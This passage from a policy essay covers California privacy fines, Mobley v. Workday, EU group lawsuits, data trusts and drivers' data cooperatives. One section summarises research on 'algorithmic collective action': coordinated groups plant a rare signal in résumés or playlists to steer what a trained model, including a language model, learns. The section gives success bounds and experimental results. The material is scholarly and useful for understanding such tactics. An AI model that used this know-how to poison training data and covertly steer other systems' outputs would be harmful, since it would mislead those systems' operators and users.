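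According to *A Tale as Old as 2020* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, Disney also told people using its television apps to opt out on another device, although it knew that opting out there wouldn't affect the apps.

People who opted out through Ford's website got an email asking them to confirm their address, and Ford treated the request as expired if they didn't confirm. According to CalPrivacy's *Order of Decision* (2026), this left "dozens" of requests unprocessed between July 2023 and March 2024. After the agency began investigating, Ford processed the requests and paid $375,703.

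PlayOn Sports, which sells digital tickets to high school events, paid $1.10 million. It let people opt out by phone or email but didn't apply those requests to the trackers on its websites (Burstein, Hutnik and Donahue, 2026, *California Continues to Actively Enforce Privacy Opt-Out Rights*). Instead, it sent people to the advertising industry's own opt-outs. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the company had begun to fix its practices before it learned of the investigation.

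General Motors and FedEx have since agreed to pay more than Disney did. FedEx agreed in November 2026 to pay $2.975 million because it had ignored browser signals and its cookie controls didn't work properly. It must also test its opt-outs every quarter, according to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026). A week later, the car rental company Hertz accepted a $1.55 million fine and a similar testing requirement.

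The agency went further with Filson, a clothing retailer. Filson must stop selling data from Californians' devices to advertising companies, or sharing it with them, until it can certify that it complies with a list of obligations, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). While the order lasts, it protects customers who never opted out as well as those who did.

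### General Motors and an insurance rule

General Motors received the largest penalty, $12.75 million, for selling driving data to two brokers. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) alleges that the company sold data about hundreds of thousands of Californians. It also alleges that the company's privacy policy at the time denied selling any driving or location data, so drivers who trusted the policy would have had no reason to opt out.

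The settlement, announced in May 2026 and subject to court approval, bans General Motors from selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The company must also delete most of the data it kept, unless drivers expressly agree otherwise, and ask the brokers to delete their copies.

Drivers in other states had paid higher premiums because of these sales, but the investigation found that Californians had not, probably because California already bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. Brokers already had the data, and an opt-out could no longer have recalled it, but the insurance rule kept it from affecting premiums in the state. Unlike an opt-out, the rule also protected people who didn't know their car was collecting data.

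### How large the penalties are

Set against the companies' revenue, these penalties are tiny. The table uses annual revenue for 2024 or the nearest financial year.

| Company | Penalty | Annual revenue | Time needed to earn the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | $12.75 million | $187 billion | 36 minutes |
| FedEx | $2.975 million | $88 billion | 18 minutes |
| Disney | $2.75 million | $91 billion | 16 minutes |
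| Lyft | $1.8 million | $5.8 billion | 2 hours 43 minutes |
| Hertz | $1.55 million | $9.1 billion | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Ford | $375,703 | $185 billion | 1 minute |

Lyft received a penalty in October 2026 for offering no opt-out in its app, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026).

The fines look more mixed relative to the number of people affected. If Ford left 50 requests unprocessed, its fine was about $7,500 per request. PlayOn has sold more than 30 million tickets nationwide. If California's share of those sales matches its share of the US population, PlayOn sold about 3.5 million tickets there, and its fine was about 31 cents per ticket.

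Whether a penalty deters a company depends mostly on how it compares with what the company gained by breaking the law. General Motors made about $20 million nationwide from the sales. California's share by population would be about $2.3 million, so the penalty was more than five times that income. But a company that saw only a one-in-ten chance of being caught would still have expected to profit.

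Johnson, Shriver and Du found that each American who opted out of targeted ads cost advertising sellers about $8.58. At that rate, Disney's $2.75 million payment equals the loss from about 320,000 opt-outs. If fewer Californians than that tried to opt out, Disney probably paid more than it gained by ignoring them. When few people opt out, honouring their choices costs a company little, so even a small fine can exceed what it gains by ignoring them.

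### Making Meta keep a choice

Campaigners can enforce an individual right for a whole country. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom did this in the case mentioned earlier, about Facebook and Instagram switching people back to a profiled feed. In October 2025, the Amsterdam court found that the switching undermined users' freedom to choose and was a dark pattern that the Digital Services Act prohibits. It treated the matter as urgent because a general election was four weeks away.

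The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice lasting and easy to reach. It set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million, which Meta earns in less than 20 minutes.

No individual user would have found such a lawsuit worth the cost, even though everyone who had chosen the other feed shared the annoyance. But the order covered only Dutch users and did nothing for people who kept the profiled feed because it was the default.

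### Who may sue for a group

European law gives organisations like Bits of Freedom several ways to go to court. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. Countries may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a German consumer association could sue Facebook under national law without naming anyone whose rights the company had violated.

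The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved organisations sue over breaches of many consumer laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. An organisation that only wants to stop a practice doesn't need any consumers to sign up.

Group claims for compensation are different, because each country chooses whether to include people by default. The Netherlands generally includes its residents unless they opt out, while Germany requires people to register. The inertia that keeps people from opting out of tracking can therefore also keep them out of a lawsuit, or leave them in one they have never read about.

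### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known American group lawsuit over automated hiring also requires people to sign up. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He filed a discrimination charge in June 2021 and sued Workday in February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

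Mobley argues that Workday's software played a part in hiring decisions by the employers he applied to, and that it disproportionately rejected people because of their race, age or disability. In 2024, the court let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. This matters for anyone rejected by a vendor's tool, because suing each employer separately would hide what the rejections had in common.

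In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Lin found that applicants aged 40 and over were "alike in the central way that matters" because Workday's system had ranked or screened them all, even though Workday's customers used its tools in different ways. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the group may include millions of people.

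Under the federal age discrimination law, each person has to choose to join a group lawsuit. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join the one over AI hiring software, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The proposed class in Kistler's case against Eightfold would instead include eligible people automatically unless they opt out.

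In January 2026, Workday argued that the age claim had no legal basis because the law lets employees, but not job applicants, challenge a practice that unintentionally harms older people. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Lin disagreed, and on July 6 she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that in June she also let claims under California law continue, despite Workday's argument that this law didn't cover its screening of people outside the state for jobs elsewhere.

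More than five years after Mobley's first complaint, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do. A victory would not get a job for an applicant rejected in 2021, but it could change the tools for later applicants. The case has already established that a vendor may have to defend its tools in court.

### Few enforcers and slow procedures

CalPrivacy grew from 40 to 54 employees in 2025, and its budget rose to $15.8 million, according to Red Clover Advisors' *CalPrivacy's 2025 Annual Report*. That is about 40 cents per Californian a year. The agency also writes regulations and runs the one-request deletion platform, so not all of its staff investigate companies.

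The agency received more than 8,000 complaints between July 2023 and September 2025, and about 150 a week by the end of that period, according to Hudson Cook's *California Privacy Protection Agency Heralds a New Era of Privacy Enforcement*. At that rate, the total would have reached roughly 17,000 by mid-November 2026. By that November, the agency had announced actions against at least eight companies and 17 data brokers, about one for every 700 complaints. Many complaints probably concern the same companies or fall outside the law, and the agency said it had hundreds of investigations open. The attorney general, who enforces the same law, took almost four years to bring eight cases.

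European regulators can be even slower. On the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the privacy organisation noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept targeted advertising. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million more than four and a half years later. From 2027, a new EU regulation will generally limit cross-border investigations to 15 months, with a possible one-year extension.

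Private lawsuits could make up for some of this shortage, but California's privacy law lets people sue only over certain data breaches, not over an ignored opt-out. EFF, an American digital rights group, has long asked for a general right to sue. Colorado's new AI law doesn't let people sue either.

Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people sue, and in 2021 Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over face recognition, 51 times California's penalty against General Motors. Later that year, Facebook announced that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion people's face templates. It cited public concern and uncertain regulation, so the lawsuit may not have been decisive. Such large settlements also give lawyers a reason to sue over technical violations that hurt nobody.

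### When the government changes its mind

Public enforcement also depends on who is in office. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, supported Mobley when Workday first tried to have his case dismissed, citing its own guidance on hiring algorithms. It later deleted that guidance. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing civil rights laws against practices that harm a group unintentionally, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

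Mobley's lawsuit survived because he, rather than the agency, had brought it. A right to sue protects a case from a change of government, but the case can still fail if judges change how they read the law.

States can fill some gaps. After the FTC closed its request for public comments on surveillance pricing (the use of personal data to set individual prices), California began its own inquiry in January 2026. The California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) says the state wrote to large retailers, grocers and hotels about the practice. But a state can't easily replace a federal regulator for people who live elsewhere.

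### Do regulators need people to complain?

Kaminski argues in *Binary Governance* (2019) that individual rights and oversight of whole systems make up for each other's weaknesses. Letting people contest a decision treats them as deserving an answer, but it corrects only one case at a time. A regulator can correct the system's design, but it does much of its work in private with the company and may come to accept the company's view of the problem. People who use their rights give the regulator information and keep some pressure on both the regulator and the company.

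If this is right, many successful cases should have begun with a person's request or complaint. The table covers 11 cases, most of them described above.

| Case | What started it | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Unclear, but a press report came first | Ban on unfair business practices |
| SyRI | Coalition of organisations | Right to private life |
| Sephora | Attorney general's sweep of an industry | Opt-out |
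| Sling TV | Attorney general's sweep | Opt-out |
| Disney | Attorney general's sweep | Opt-out |
| Ford | Agency's inquiry into carmakers | Opt-out |
| General Motors | Agency's inquiry and a press report | Notice and limits on reusing data |
| PlayOn | Agency's investigation | Opt-out |
| Tractor Supply | One customer's complaint | Opt-out and other rights |
| Bits of Freedom v. Meta | Campaign group | Choice of feed |
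| *Mobley v. Workday* | One rejected applicant | Discrimination law |

Only two of the 11 cases clearly began with an individual. In PlayOn's case, a consumer complained while the investigation was under way, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026). The 11 are prominent cases, not a random sample. The count would favor Kaminski more if it included *SCHUFA*, which began when a woman asked a credit agency about her data.

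The split makes sense because an investigator can find a broken opt-out by testing it herself, without waiting for a complaint. A rejection or a bad credit score is visible mainly to the person who receives it, and the two cases in which someone challenged such a result, *Mobley* and *SCHUFA*, both began with that person. Tractor Supply, a retailer that paid $1.35 million in 2025, is a partial exception. The agency began investigating its opt-outs after a consumer complained, and went on to fault how the company informed job applicants of their rights.

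Complaints may matter less than the legal right to opt out, without which California would have had no case against Ford. The agency can also act when few people have used that right. In August 2026, it penalised the data broker LocateSmarter for violations that included demanding part of people's Social Security numbers, although the company had received only a handful of opt-out requests, according to Willkie (2026).

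This supports Kaminski's view that the two forms of governance work together, but it also partly supports Waldman's worry that rights crowd out stronger reforms. When a company broke an opt-out law, the remedy was usually a better opt-out, which helps only the few people who use it. The orders against Rite Aid, SyRI and General Motors relied on general limits on what an operator may do, and they changed what happened to everyone's data. A regulator with 54 employees also has less time for hiring tools when it spends its time on cookie controls.

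California's rules on automated decisions will test this from January 2027. CalPrivacy can check from outside whether an employer offers an opt-out. An employer doesn't have to offer one if its recruiters really analyse the scores, but to check that, CalPrivacy will need the employer's records or a tip from an employee. Few applicants complained under New York City's hiring law, so applicants in California are unlikely to supply many leads.

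## Data trusts and other bodies that act for a group

One rejected applicant can tell a regulator very little about a hiring tool, but several hundred who combined their records might reveal a pattern. They could also bargain with the company or withdraw their data as a group. Scholars and campaigners have proposed several kinds of organisation to do this for their members, and a few exist.

### How a data trust would work

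In a trust under English law, one person, the trustee, holds a right for someone else's benefit. Delacroix and Lawrence's *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) proposes using trusts to hold rights over personal data.

1. People choose a trust whose aims they share and place their data rights in it, such as the rights to see, move and erase their data. The data can stay where they are.
2. The trustees owe the members undivided loyalty, and a court can intervene if they favour anyone else.
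3. The trustees negotiate with companies over how they may use the data. Someone joining a social network would name her trust instead of accepting the network's terms.
4. If a company uses the data in a way the trust rejects, the trustees demand erasure.
5. A member who disagrees with the trustees moves to another trust.

One data trust might favour medical research, another might seek the highest payment, and a third might share as little as possible. Members would choose a trust instead of making hundreds of separate decisions about their data. An authorised agent also saves people work, but it only files requests that each person could have made alone, whereas trustees could bargain for all their members.

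### Cooperatives, unions and licensed intermediaries

| Body | Who decides | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, within the trust's terms | Its members, under a duty that courts enforce |
| Data cooperative | Members, usually by voting | Its members, under its own rules |
| Trade union or workers' group | Elected officials or staff | Workers, often in disputes over pay |
| Data intermediation service | The company that runs it | People or firms that share data, and those that use them |
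| Data altruism organisation | The non-profit that runs it | A public purpose, such as research |

The last two are categories in the EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023. The Council of the EU (2026) describes intermediation services as helping people and companies share data. These services must stay neutral, but they don't have to bargain for anyone or help people refuse.

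These categories overlap. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, also pools drivers' data. *From policy to practice in data governance and responsible data stewardship* (Powar, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) describes this pooling as operating under the framework of a data trust.

### What a group can bargain with

In the earlier example of a rare occupation with 400 records, the standard error doubled when 300 people refused. One person withdrawing alone would raise it by only about 0.13%, which no company would pay to avoid. When 300 withdraw together, the increase averages 0.33% per person, more than two and a half times as much. With a million records, the same 300 withdrawals would raise the error by only 0.015%, and doubling it would take 750,000 withdrawals. So a small group has bargaining power only if its data are scarce.

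In *Data Leverage* (2020), Nicholas Vincent and colleagues call a coordinated withdrawal of data a data strike. They note that its effect depends on whether the law makes companies retrain or delete models already trained on the data. A strike should therefore work better against a service that constantly needs new data, such as a traffic map, than against a finished model. Researchers have simulated data strikes, but nobody seems to have measured a real one that made a company change its model.

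People also have reasons not to join a strike. A driver who keeps using an app during a strike still benefits if the strike succeeds, and the company can offer better terms to anyone who breaks it. A trust would reduce this problem because the trustees, rather than each member, would decide when to withdraw. But members can leave, so a company could still try to lure them away.

### Changing the data instead of withholding them

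A group can also keep supplying data but change them in a coordinated way, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. In the model that Moritz Hardt and colleagues published in 2023, a fraction α of the population takes part, as *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of related work, explains. Members add a rare signal to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and pair it with the outcome they want the system to learn. If the company trains the most accurate classifier it can, the share of people who would get that outcome by using the signal is at least

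1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary records that already contain the signal, and Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strongly those records point to a different outcome.

Suppose one person in 1,000 takes part, the signal appears in one ordinary record in 100,000, and Δ has its worst value, 1. The group succeeds at least 99% of the time (1 − 999 × 0.00001). If the signal already appears in one ordinary record in 1,000, the formula guarantees almost nothing. A tiny group with a rare signal can therefore strongly affect how a model treats that signal, even though the group's withdrawal would barely affect the model's overall accuracy.

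Hardt and colleagues tested this with a language model that classified freelancers' skills from tens of thousands of résumés, and found that very small groups could control the result. Job applicants would find it harder to do the same. Freelancers can state their own skills, but employers decide who gets hired or does well, so applicants can't easily attach the outcome they want to their data.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study in which simulated fans placed an artist's song at chosen points in their playlists. Changing one playlist did little, but fans who together controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often in that data. Other users' recommendations barely changed. The researchers used a model released by a streaming service but did not test the live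 service. They left building an app to organise fans for later work.

Later research has found limits to these tactics. In experiments reported in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a second group acting at the same time reduced the first group's success by as much as 75%. This matters because real campaigns are usually fragmented, as Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues observe in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026). This interference also creates a problem for Delacroix and Lawrence, who want many competing trusts, because competition divides members' bargaining power even though it lets them switch trusts.

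*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no individual's data have much influence on a model. This noise also makes it harder for a group to influence the model.

### What organisers have built

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran three data trust pilots in 2018 and 2019, on food waste, the illegal wildlife trade and city data. The pilots mostly concerned data sharing between organisations. A legal report for the institute concluded that data could not form the basis of a legal trust because data isn't property in the required sense. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust would hold people's rights over the data, much as a trustee can hold the right to be paid from a bank account.

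In 2022, another British programme, the Data Trusts Initiative, backed three pilots closer to their proposal. One examined whether a trust could reassure patients who had opted out of sharing their GP records. None of these pilots seems to have become a trust that bargains with companies on behalf of many members.

The Swiss health cooperative MIDATA, founded in 2015, has lasted longer. Account holders store their health data on its encrypted platform and choose which research projects may use the data. Those who also become members govern the cooperative at a general assembly, and an ethics board they elect reviews researchers' requests, according to a New York Times article quoted in MIDATA's *My Data*. MIDATA's main descriptions of itself give no membership or funding figures, so its size is hard to judge. The cooperative gives people control over sharing their data, but doesn't try to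 change how a lender or an employer scores them.

Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, helped ride-hailing and delivery drivers analyse their hours and earnings. Its app was free, and it sold aggregate data to city governments, according to Axios' *Attempting to reform gig work via co-ops* (2021). The Rockefeller and Mozilla foundations also supported it. Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data* quotes its co-founder, who said that drivers used the results to choose which platforms to work for. This did not change the platforms' algorithms.

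By March 2024, the Platform Co-op Directory listed the cooperative as having ten members, a count that may leave out ordinary users of the app, and named "finding funding" as one of the cooperative's challenges. A research group, the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, has since taken over the project, according to *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* (2024). Device Analyzer, a British project that collected phone data for researchers, has shut down. Powar and colleagues, one of whom helped maintain it, say that slow manual transfers and contracts had limited its growth.

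### Registered intermediaries and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission expected the Data Governance Act to produce 100 to 150 data intermediation services, but only 27 had registered by November 2025. Some governments were late in naming the authorities that handle registration, which explains part of the shortfall. The Act also limits what intermediaries may do with data, and many say they can't earn enough without selling analysis or other extra services. Very few data altruism organisations seem to have registered.

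The Digital Omnibus would merge the Act into another EU law, the Data Act, according to the European Parliament. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that registration would become voluntary, and only registered providers could use the official EU label. Providers would no longer have to run the service through a separate company, which costs an estimated €40,000 a year.

The Commission estimated that this saving could bring in 21 to 36 more providers, but it based that figure on the 150 providers it once expected. Applying the same percentages to the 27 that had registered gives about four to six more.

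EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* warns that voluntary registration with weaker safeguards could make the trust label mean little. The final rules may differ from the Commission's proposal, since a draft report from Parliament's two lead committees contains new provisions on intermediaries, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

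### What drivers' groups have achieved

Worker Info Exchange has produced some of the strongest evidence for pooling data. UK drivers sign a document authorizing it to request their data from Uber. Uber typically sends 40 to 45 files per driver, which few drivers could interpret alone.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 of these drivers between 2016 and 2024. In 2023, Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately. In the following year, Uber's median share of the fare rose, and on some trips its share reached 50%. Passengers paid more, but most drivers earned less per hour and waited longer for work. The drivers were volunteers, so their losses may not be typical, and the study can't fully separate the algorithm's effect from other changes over the period.

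No individual driver could have found this pattern, because Uber doesn't show drivers what each passenger paid and forbids them to ask. In December 2024, it began to show drivers its average weekly share, but it still doesn't show them its share of each fare.

In Colorado, a drivers' union failed to pass a transparency bill in 2023. Some organisers said it failed because platform lobbyists could cite internal data that the union couldn't match. The union then worked with researchers on a similar project, an app that collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025, *FairFare*). Organisers said the results influenced the wording and passage of a 2024 law requiring platforms to disclose more about fares and pay. The law also covers drivers who contributed no data, though disclosure doesn't by itself change the pay that the algorithm sets.

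Worker Info Exchange also brought the court case that led to Uber's €584,000 penalty in 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Its founders had earlier won a UK Supreme Court case that gave Uber drivers the minimum wage and holiday pay. That victory changed how Uber treated drivers more than any data request has, but it rested on employment law.

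In September 2026, its international arm sued Uber in Amsterdam over dynamic pay. The lawsuit claims that Uber's pay-setting system has breached privacy laws and pushed down earnings (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*). It covers drivers in seven countries and alleges that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). It also alleges that Uber unlawfully trained the algorithm on drivers' past data. Uber "categorically rejected the allegations" (MLex, 2026, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers*). If the drivers win, the court could change the algorithm.

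### Obstacles and replies

Inertia limits recruitment to these bodies, just as it limits opting out. Litigation Finance Insider estimates that the new pricing model applied to 100,000 UK drivers when it began. The 258 drivers who gave their data to the study equal about 0.26% of that number, close to the 0.23% opt-out rate for AdChoices. That can be enough people for an audit, but it is too few for a data strike.

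Delacroix and Lawrence worried that data trusts would mainly help people who already understood the risks. They suggest that governments could assign people who don't choose a trust to a publicly funded default, as some countries do with pensions. People would get regular reminders that they could leave. This would enrol people who wouldn't otherwise join, but most members would then have trustees they had never chosen, and Delacroix and Lawrence urge great caution.

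The law is another obstacle. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to complain or sue for them, but doesn't provide for handing over the rights to see, move or erase data. Delacroix and Lawrence argue that national laws could allow people to hand over these rights without breaching EU law, because companies' duties would stay the same. A group can already make access requests with each person's permission, as Worker Info Exchange does using signed authorisations. But companies can resist, and Calacci and colleagues report that platforms' failure to comply hampered Worker Info Exchange's work.

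Even if trustees could exercise all of their members' rights, those rights would be no stronger than when members exercise them themselves. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that credit agencies can often refuse requests to erase data or objections to its use by citing an overriding legitimate interest, and that the right to move data doesn't apply to these agencies. A trust could demand better explanations of credit scores and press for better terms, but it couldn't count on being able to withdraw its members' data.

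If a trust withdraws data, the company may learn the same patterns from people outside the trust. Delacroix and Lawrence answer that a trust gains influence as it grows, and that specialised trusts can negotiate with larger ones to combine their data. Their argument is more convincing for patients with a rare disease than for job applicants with ordinary careers, whose records an employer could easily replace.

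Trustees may come to serve whoever pays them. The duty of loyalty and members' freedom to leave both help, but a member has to notice a bad deal before she can sue over it or leave. Delacroix and Lawrence also ask who would pay for trustees' insurance, since a right to sue is worth little if the trustee can't afford compensation. They raise the possibility of public funding and a professional regulator.

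Innsworth Capital, a litigation funder, is paying for the drivers' case against Uber. Such funders usually take a share of any compensation, so they may prefer a quick cash settlement to a longer fight over the algorithm that sets drivers' pay, even if drivers would gain more from changing it.
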